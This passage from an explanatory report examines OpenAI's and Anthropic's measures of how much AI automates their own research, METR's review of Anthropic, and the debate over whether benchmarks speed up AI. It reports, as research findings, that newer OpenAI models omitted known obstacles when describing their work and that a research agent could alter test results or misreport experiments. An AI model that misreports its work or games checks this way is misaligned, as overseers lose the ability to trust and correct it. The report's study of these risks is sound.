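Eight months earlier, *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, had proposed separate scales for ability and autonomy. On the ability scale, an "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better, and a "competent" one matches at least half of skilled adults. The higher levels are "expert" (90%), "virtuoso" (99%) and "superhuman" (better than everyone). The autonomy scale describes the AI's role as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent. A consultant does substantial work, but only when asked, while an agent is fully autonomous.

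Morris and colleagues argue that greater ability makes more autonomy possible without making it desirable. A company might want to keep a highly able system as a consultant because a mistake would be expensive or staff need to keep their skills. Each role also has its own risks. For example, people may trust a consultant too much, and a fully autonomous agent could pursue the wrong goals.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. It names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent that repaired the calendar program could work at several of these levels with the same model. It could ask the programmer which function to edit, ask only for approval before changing the official code, or make the repair overnight while the programmer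 watched a log.

However, an agent's ability limits how much a company can sensibly delegate to it, whatever the product's design. A programmer who has to step in every ten minutes is not an observer, even if the product's settings say otherwise. The company chooses a level of autonomy below that limit. A time horizon estimates the limit for certain software tasks, but it can't determine which level a company should choose.

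### An intern by September 2026

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wanted an AI system that could help with research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and a stronger one that could work as a researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. He added that OpenAI might "totally fail" at this.

These goals clearly influenced what OpenAI worked on. Heaven reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (MIT Technology Review, 2026) that the automated researcher had become the company's "North Star" for the next few years, bringing together its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Unaided research is a target by the definition used in earlier cases, because OpenAI named it as a goal and organised research around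 it.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. It defined an intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. It also noted that the definition leaves a lot to people, since the tasks are well defined and a person directs the work.

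People still set OpenAI's research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. In the previous six months, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had involved at least one human intervention.

Much of the September evidence was about how much agents were used. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less total time than the staff worked. eWeek points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends a day on a task and fails adds as much to the figure as one that succeeds. OpenAI has since repeated the figure in an essay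 for a business audience about customers' growing use of its models.

The researchers also ran more experiments, but OpenAI acknowledged that its computing power had grown too. The fall in requests for technical help is more specific evidence. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance drop in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Agents had apparently taken over this work, although it involved fixing known systems.

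OpenAI's success rates do not show whether the agents can do work that takes "a few days", because the longest tasks they cover take four to eight hours. Extending the curve fitted earlier to OpenAI's October figures suggests that agents would complete only about 17% of three-day tasks without help, up from about 3% in March. The estimate is rough, and an intern by OpenAI's definition may have help.

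### What agents do on OpenAI's own work

In November, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones, up from 23% and 13% in March. These rates count successes without human help on work that staff had actually handed over. Success varied much more by kind of work than by length of task. The table combines OpenAI's rates with two from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, a Russian account of the same report.

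| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

The agents currently fail about seven times in ten when they try to build training environments. This matters for the training methods described earlier, because agents that could make sound training tasks by themselves would remove one of the main limits on training their successors.

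Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the delegated tasks and coding the rest, the overall success rate is 36%. If researchers learn that agents are good at monitoring and raise its share to half, the overall rate rises to 52%, although the agents haven't improved.

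Harder tasks can also push the rate down. In September OpenAI found that researchers were giving agents more complex tasks as the year went on. If researchers give a better model harder problems, it may fail as often as the old one did on easier ones. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to run old and new models on the same sample of real tasks.

The method may also overstate the agents' abilities. For the September report, an AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. Open-ended research is more likely to be excluded than a repair that a test can confirm, so the bias toward verifiable tasks affects even measurements of real work.

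According to Infobae's report on the November figures, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per researcher per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher used about $2,400 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers, up from about $1,500 in September. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* puts the figure for the heaviest tenth of users at $23,000 or more, and cautions that these figures don't show that science is moving faster. Spending also rises when staff switch to a more expensive model or let agents run longer.

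### The same ability as a danger

OpenAI's safety policy treats progress towards an automated researcher as a risk. *OpenAI framework* (Buntz, 2025) reported that the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework warned that AI able to improve itself could bring a "major acceleration in the rate of AI R&D". Under that version, a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. The Critical threshold covers fully automated AI research, and the framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development at that point until it has defined adequate safeguards.

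GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is the first model that OpenAI has released to customers after judging that it met the High threshold, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not meet it. Three days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had not placed at High, OpenAI declared that it had reached its intern goal. The two judgments are compatible, since an intern is less capable than the mid-career engineer that the High threshold describes.

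A High rating required OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards, which a company that cared only about speed would have wanted to avoid. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for admitting the result. But the rating also advertises the model's ability to help with research, so OpenAI had a reason to want it too.

The system card lists five tests of self-improvement ability. They ask a model to:

- find out why a past OpenAI experiment failed;
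- write a faster program for one of OpenAI's chips;
- shorten the training of a small language model;
- improve an already trained model;
- train a model on competition data.

All five have results that can be checked, so the threshold, like the benchmarks, gives little evidence of whether a model can choose a research direction. Mowshowitz thinks the tests don't give a great picture by themselves but are good enough alongside experience of using the model inside OpenAI.

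OpenAI also surveyed its researchers, and 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae. This is almost the same comparison that defines the High threshold. The survey measures uplift, or how much the model helps people, while the success rates measure what agents do alone. Researchers can strongly prefer an agent that fails half its tasks if the failures waste little time and are easy to spot.

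The survey was small, and the researchers do not pay for either kind of help. At $2,400 a day, a median researcher's AI use would cost about $600,000 over 250 working days at developer prices, well above the $300,000 to $400,000 base salary that Mechanize offered engineers. In other questions, 101 research staff said what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's members and, separately, 30% of its computing power. The answers show that staff value the agents highly, but people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

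OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles they knew about when describing their work, which makes careful review more important. OpenAI also warns in the system card that a research agent could alter test results or give misleading accounts of experiments in ways that might look like ordinary work. If people check less as agents do more, such errors could pass into the training or evaluation of later models.

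### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Internal data can show whether a time horizon predicts success on real work. As noted earlier, Naam found in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmark-based horizons at 80% success were 33 times the 16 minutes in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the nine minutes in Google's. Google published data for only one period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon, so its trend is unknown.

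Naam estimated horizons for newer models from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than from METR's direct measurements of those models. He relied on a pattern among the models METR has measured, where a score five points higher is associated with a doubling of the 80% horizon. His ratios imply about nine hours for OpenAI's and about six for Google's.

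This extrapolation adds uncertainty, because a five-point error in the index, or in how the relationship holds for newer models, would double or halve the ratio. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's internal version of the index, that the most powerful models can do tasks that take 30 to 40 hours. The benchmark side can therefore vary several-fold depending on which index and models the forecaster chooses.

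The extrapolation accounts for only part of the gap. The longest measured 80% horizon in Naam's article is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times the 16 minutes at OpenAI. That comparison probably understates the gap, because METR tested Mythos months before October and OpenAI's staff were using newer models.

The time estimates may explain most of the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert could be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers already know their own systems. Dividing the ratios by ten gives 3.3 with the extrapolated horizon and 1.5 with the measured one, while dividing by three gives 11 and 5. OpenAI describes its figure only as the estimated time a human would take, so nobody outside the company can tell which adjustment is right.

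Naam's claim that the gap is widening depends heavily on which success rate is used. The curve fitted earlier to OpenAI's figures implies that the 50% horizon doubles every five months, while the 80% horizon, the less reliable estimate, doubles only about every 19 months. Delegating harder tasks would also make progress look slower than it was.

Naam's evidence supports the claim that benchmark horizons overstate what agents do unaided on real research, though they may overstate it by a factor closer to three than to thirty. It is weaker evidence that the gap will keep growing, because it covers only a few months, and the tasks were changing during that time.

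### A researcher by March 2028

OpenAI says its next goal is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Its September report gives no task length, success rate or limit on human help for this goal, so OpenAI will again have to decide for itself whether it has succeeded. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has a more ambitious vision, which Heaven reports as "a whole research lab in a data center" that works indefinitely. Such a lab would be near the top of the five-level scale.

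Deciding what to study may be the hardest part of research to automate. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety still credited people with every idea they named. These recollections are weak evidence of a trend, because it is hard to divide credit for an idea that emerges in conversation.

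OpenAI's staff also complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up. One pretraining researcher thought he was still better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

An outside test found similar weaknesses. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how a Princeton-led team asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers for the papers' main research questions. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of AI use and computing power to answer them. The researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

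The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats to the paper instead of trying something else. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

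This does not contradict OpenAI's claim to have built an intern, which covers only well-defined tasks. It is more relevant to the 2028 goal. But two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The experiment also predates the release of GPT-6 Astra, so newer models might do better.

OpenAI has doubts about how far to go. Its September report says it does not yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely, and its November report denies any "intention to pursue full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI). Documented work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any of its main research areas. Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that on the weekend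 OpenAI announced its intern, Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, but OpenAI kept the date of March 2028.

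## Anthropic's measures of AI-led research: a warning and an advertisement

Anthropic also publishes figures on how much of its research its own models do. It presents them as a reason for the world to prepare a way of slowing AI down. But automating that research is Anthropic's core business plan, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, so the same figures may worry regulators and attract investors. If research speeds up enough, Anthropic's own policy calls for stronger safeguards.

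### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic made its first prominent claims of this kind in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, where it also called for a way to slow or pause AI development worldwide. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic argued that if one company paused alone, another would take the lead.

According to the essay, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa (2026) found that if the new code is as good and concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with him. The assumption about the code is also doubtful, because agents can easily produce long code.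 The Next Web reports that human review of the code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

In September Anthropic published a more direct measure, the R&D Automation Index, which grades the company's AI research and development by how much of the work Claude does. The headline figure is the share at the level Anthropic calls AL4, where Claude "leads" and people supervise. It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes AL4 as Claude doing the work from end to end, still with people supervising.

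Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A model may rate another version's work too highly, or miss the moment when a person's suggestion rescued a project. Human ratings of a sample of work from both months would show how much this matters.

Claude's share of projects can also rise without people doing less. Suppose researchers lead 99 projects in February and Claude leads one. By August the researchers still lead 99, but Claude leads 35, most of them experiments that nobody would previously have had time for. Claude's share has risen from 1% to 26%. Something like this may be happening, since one Anthropic researcher told METR that people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

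Forecasters have already extended the trend. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may almost fully automate it by the end of that year. A straight line through the two headline figures reaches 50% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve reaches it in October 2026.

### Two years of progress in one

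Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a capability threshold for AI research. As Rodriguez describes it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have security that could stop the world's best-resourced hackers from stealing its models. It also plans to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development.

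The threshold is based on how fast research progresses, and the index on how much of the work Claude leads. If Claude only assisted people, research could run twice as fast with an index of zero. If Claude led 26% of the projects and none produced anything useful, the index would be 26% and progress would be no faster.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. According to METR, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR also considered the staff survey Anthropic had relied on weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

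In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic wrote that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", so it had not reached the threshold. It invited METR to examine the claim.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff surveys and counts of merged code. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

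The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he could not get a clear explanation of how it differs from Epoch's own version. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, while progress in mathematics affects Epoch's more.

METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

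| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | Less than 2 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, from benchmark scores | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, from all its evidence | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's benchmark estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. Outsiders therefore could not have made the measurement that matters for the threshold.

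METR estimates that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, though it stresses that this is uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Scores also began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, which is consistent with AI being a cause. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, which suggests that the projects Claude "leads" are not yet the main cause of the speed-up.

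Staff gave much higher estimates of their own gains. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff had reported half that a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor.

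The estimate of AI's share makes it harder to say whether Anthropic has reached its threshold. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other causes alone would have raised the rate to 1.2 times its old level, and AI raised it from 1.2 to 2, a factor of about 1.7. METR's central estimate is therefore a little short of the threshold if the threshold covers only the effect of AI, and almost exactly at it if it covers the total rate. Cotra read her METR colleagues' report alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already passed the threshold. The difference between 1.7 and 2 is small compared with METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

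### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on redacted material. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report on uncutnews.ch, includes METR's warning that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

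Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. McCandlish is making a reasonable safety argument, but he is also telling investors that Anthropic has a valuable method its competitors lack.

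METR's independence matters more because readers cannot check the evidence. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access and for free use of their models. Mother Jones reports that one of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR disclosed the offer, and its updated policy would require the person to step aside. No METR staff owned Anthropic shares at the time.

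### Other explanations for the speed-up

The philosopher Toby Ord, whose objection Rodriguez describes, attributes part of the rise in benchmark scores to Mythos's training run, which was much larger than earlier ones. Such an increase usually brings a one-off gain, and without it, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In the example above, this would mean 21 points a year, with the other seven or so points coming from the size of one model. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the scores, which were only the main part of its reasoning that Anthropic did not redact. He may be right, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

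Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its speed-up looks smaller when METR compares its models with those of other companies instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration. Alternatively, rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, so their scores overstated their lead. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, expected to cast doubt on METR's result when he tested it with public data, but he ended up convinced.

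Progress may also have become easier for a time. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes part of the recent speed-up to advances such as reinforcement learning, which gave companies more improvement for the same research effort. Such gains could run out. Davidson still thinks METR's report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

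Rising spending is harder to assess. METR found that training compute grew no faster than before, but it was still growing, and so was spending on everything else. By its November filing, Anthropic had committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, almost all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Critics cited by Mother Jones note that companies may not be able to keep increasing their spending at this pace. If they cannot, progress could slow even if METR is right about what caused the recent acceleration.

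Like every benchmark discussed so far, Anthropic's index mostly covers work that a program can check. If judgment has improved more slowly than coding, the pace of improvement in overall research ability has not doubled. METR lists this as a reason its estimate could be too high, but it also thinks index scores have sometimes understated real-world effects. Mathematics scores, for example, have not accelerated much, although AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

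OpenAI's results also give some reason for caution. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI used a similar measure and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. This may reflect a real difference between the companies. But OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, so if AI assistance alone were enough to double the pace, OpenAI should have seen a larger effect.

### Reasons to want a high number and a low one

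The share offering gave Anthropic a reason to want high figures. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), so buyers were paying mainly for future growth. Evidence that Claude helps to build better versions of itself makes that growth seem more likely. The offering also overlapped with the publication of Anthropic's measures. Anthropic submitted its first confidential draft to the US securities regulator on 1 June (The National Law Review, *Anthropic's S-1*), days before Fortune covered its essay. The index followed in September, and the prospectus became public on 26 October.

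None of this shows that Anthropic chose or adjusted a measure to please investors. McCandlish says the project with METR began earlier in the year because Anthropic expected progress to accelerate. The company also redacted the evidence that would probably have made the speed-up most convincing. There is no public record of Anthropic making a training or release decision to raise the index. Anthropic clearly wants to automate research, but the index does not yet meet the definition of a target used in earlier cases.

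The threshold creates the opposite incentive, since a speed-up below two lets Anthropic avoid the cost of extra security and monitoring. The record here is somewhat more suspicious, because METR had found the February argument inadequate and the August estimate was just below the threshold. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. The August statement was therefore accurate, but nobody could measure progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. However, real progress towards the threshold would also have produced a series of estimates just below it.

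Despite this incentive, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing after METR's report that it had crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expected from its next models. Securities law may partly explain the admission, because investors can sue a company that leaves a serious known risk out of its prospectus. The admission did not obviously hurt the sale. NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reports that by the fourth day of meetings with investors, orders had reached about six times the number of shares on offer. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, according to tv3.lt's *„Claude“ kūrėja žengia į biržą*, which works out at about $83 a share, above the advertised range of $70 to $78. The orders don't show whether investors saw the speed-up as an attraction or ignored it.

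Rodriguez writes that Anthropic announced no new safeguards in the filing and said only that it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on where the company stands against its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

A company can also avoid the burden of reaching a threshold by changing what it promised to do at that point. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safeguards without first fully defining the fourth, breaking a 2023 promise to do so. A spokesperson replied that an October 2024 policy revision had replaced that commitment, and Anthropic later added that its current policy does define capability thresholds for the fourth level.

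## Does measuring autonomy speed it up? METR and its critics

METR, which drew the time-horizon graph and reviewed Anthropic's internal data, began as a warning system. Beth Barnes, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, founded it in 2022 with the researcher Paul Christiano under the name ARC Evals. It became a separate organisation in December 2023, according to The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, an interview with Barnes and her colleague David Rein. METR says its job is to find out whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their agents, so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions.

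In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein says METR worries most about AI systems taking over so much AI research that progress accelerates sharply. Measuring how close AI is to that point also helps people who want to reach it sooner. Some critics who share METR's worries think its graph has done more to hasten the danger than to prevent it.

### How a measurement could add speed

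Guthmann (2026), in *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, asked forum readers whether benchmarks do more good than harm, and listed faster development first among the harms. Nick Laing replied that benchmarks give companies clear targets to race for and better tools for measuring progress, and that they encourage investment. Benchmarks also provide tasks that companies can imitate in training. Each of these four ways of speeding up development would leave different evidence.

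*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who made one of METR's tasks, makes the argument about targets most fully. It compares the time horizon to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Carver Mead, who coined that name, said in 1992 that to people in the industry the law was about "what you're allowed to believe" and did not feel like a physical law. Gordon Moore called it "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy" in 2000, because every company invested enough to keep up with the curve.

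The equivalent evidence for AI would be a company plan that sets a budget or a release date in order to stay on METR's curve. No such plan is public. OpenAI's dated goals are for an automated intern and an automated researcher, and do not include a time horizon. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Measuring is not enough anymore* objects that AI progress follows scaling laws, which relate ability to inputs such as computing power and do not depend on anyone's will. This is a good point about how much ability a given amount of computing power produces, but people decide how much computing power to buy, and the comparison with Moore's law is about those decisions.

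Measuring progress better includes finding better ways to draw ability out of a model, which evaluators call elicitation. In the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Barnes reported that a little tailoring and scaffolding made a very big difference to some models' results. An evaluator that publishes its scaffolding gives companies a better harness for free. To confirm that this speeds up autonomy, we would need to find a company that improved its product by adopting one of METR's techniques. Published scaffolding may have mattered when few companies had good harnesses of their own, but it probably matters little now, since METR found no significant difference between its standard harnesses and the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

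The essay argues that METR's graph has probably brought in more venture funding, because Sequoia advised founders to bet on long-horizon agents and venture capitalists are "herd animals". Better evidence would show that an investor would have put in less money without the graph, or that funding rounds followed METR's results more closely than they followed revenue. Cognition's valuation doesn't provide this evidence, because it followed the company's revenue.

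The graph would need to have a large effect to bring AI progress forward by much. Suppose spending on AI doubles every year and progress depends on how much companies spend. If the graph permanently raised spending by 10%, companies would reach each level of spending about 50 days earlier. A 1% increase would bring it forward by five days. The same reasoning applies to talent, and asking new employees of AI companies why they joined would provide evidence of the graph's effect there. The graph may also have drawn people into safety work, though Barnes described METR in early 2025 as "super starved for talent".

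Evidence of imitation would be training environments built from METR's public tasks, or a model that does much better on those tasks than on private ones of the same kind and length. Opus 4.6's horizon drops when the public tasks are removed, but this is weak evidence because the drop comes mostly from a few problems. Rein says in The Transcript Desk that companies' training data now resembles METR's tasks more than either resembles economically relevant work chosen at random. This could happen without copying, because METR and the companies both favour coding tasks that a program can check.

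Some benchmarks consist of tasks that people find easy and current models fail. Barnes says that AI companies make synthetic training data aimed at such gaps, and scores then rise sharply. METR did not select its tasks for current models' weaknesses, so they are a poorer guide to what a company should fix next. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* nevertheless takes the view that companies are trying to raise their time horizons and that this contributes noticeably to short-term progress, but it gives no example.

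### METR's reasons for measuring

The reply that companies would measure autonomy anyway is partly right. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Barnes and her host discuss the evaluations that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already run on their own models. These would give the companies goals and feedback without METR. But investors have more reason to trust a chart of a company's progress when it comes from a nonprofit that takes no payment from the company. METR's independence therefore makes its warnings more credible, but it also makes its graph better advertising for the companies.

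Barnes's main argument is that the gap between what companies have internally and what outsiders have examined should not become arbitrarily large. She therefore thinks that concentrating on tests before a public release can even be harmful, because a company could build a very dangerous model and use it internally while outsiders wait for a product. She would rather companies assess the risks before training, when they have not yet spent a fortune on the model.

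In *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*, a summary of the same interview, Barnes warns against assuming experts are "on top of this". Outside testers have since found it harder to keep up. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, often through a connection shared with other testers that limits how much they can run.

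METR's work has given outsiders new information. Mowshowitz points out that METR's own team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, while METR estimated about two. It is less clear that such information makes anyone act. Michael Dickens, replying to Guthmann, argues that people with power ignore warnings. His example is that Anthropic and OpenAI released models that, by the companies' own findings, might have crossed thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

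Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, makes a similar argument in *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?*, a discussion of a new benchmark. She thinks that no scientific result will replace advocacy, and that findings need to come with policies and enforcement. Jim Babcock replied that experts also use evaluations to understand their own situation. Ngo (2024) argued in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* that tests of automated AI research worry only people who already believe AI threatens humanity's survival. Daniel Eth disputed this.

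In one clear case, a measurement changed what a company was willing to say. After METR's review, Anthropic admitted to investors that it had crossed its threshold for AI research, though it added no new safeguards. A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* offers a longer-term defence, arguing that lawmakers will find it easier to require outside testing if capable testers already exist. If such a law passes, METR's early work will look much more useful than its effects so far suggest.

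METR could keep some of these benefits while reducing the publicity. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects human oversight. It suggests that companies share commercially sensitive figures only with auditors or key government officials, and that governments set up confidential reporting and possibly publish industry-wide totals. Keeping the data confidential would give investors less to get excited about, but the public would have to rely on someone else's judgment, as readers of the redacted Anthropic report already do.

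METR says in its defence that it keeps most of its tasks private. This addresses only the worry that companies will copy the tasks, because investors still read the public graph of the results.

### Paying for agent benchmarks in the name of safety

The argument predates METR's graph. In November 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited researchers to apply for money to build benchmarks for AI agents. The foundation noted in its call that almost no benchmarks measured progress towards the extreme capabilities that many experts thought possible within years. *Open Phil releases RFPs for LLM benchmarks and forecasting*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the call's aim of bringing researchers with very different starting points closer to agreement about near-term risks.

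The foundation expected the work to speed up AI development. Cotra (2023), in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, reproduces an email telling colleagues that she expected it to shorten the time until superhuman AI. Benchmarks might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, or help researchers improve their systems. She thought the benefits outweighed the risk, because better measurements could convince people that powerful AI was close and support rules that take effect at set levels of capability.

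Before going ahead with the grants, Cotra tried to guard against the "unilateralist's curse". If any one of ten people can take a risky action alone, the most optimistic will act even if the other nine are right to hold back. She sent a survey to 47 people who had worked full-time on AI's existential risks for several years. Of the 30 who replied, 11 were positive about the grants, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, one leaned negative and nobody was firmly negative. Their first instincts were less favourable, with 16 positive and 11 torn.

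This is good evidence that Cotra was not an outlier in her field, but weaker evidence that the grants were wise. She chose whom to ask, although she tried to include different schools of thought, and the 17 who had not replied might have answered differently. The respondents were also predicting the effects of grants that had not been made. Some positive answers were conditional. Oliver Habryka leaned positive but said it depended on how much the money would pay for better agents. He would have objected to a $5 million training run on game environments, but projects under about $1 million seemed fine to him.

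Nate Soares, who answered "no idea", had a different objection, which would hold even if benchmarks did not speed AI up at all. He thought evaluations could easily create a false sense of security, and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do once dangerous capabilities appeared. He wanted people to work on hard limits to AI capabilities instead.

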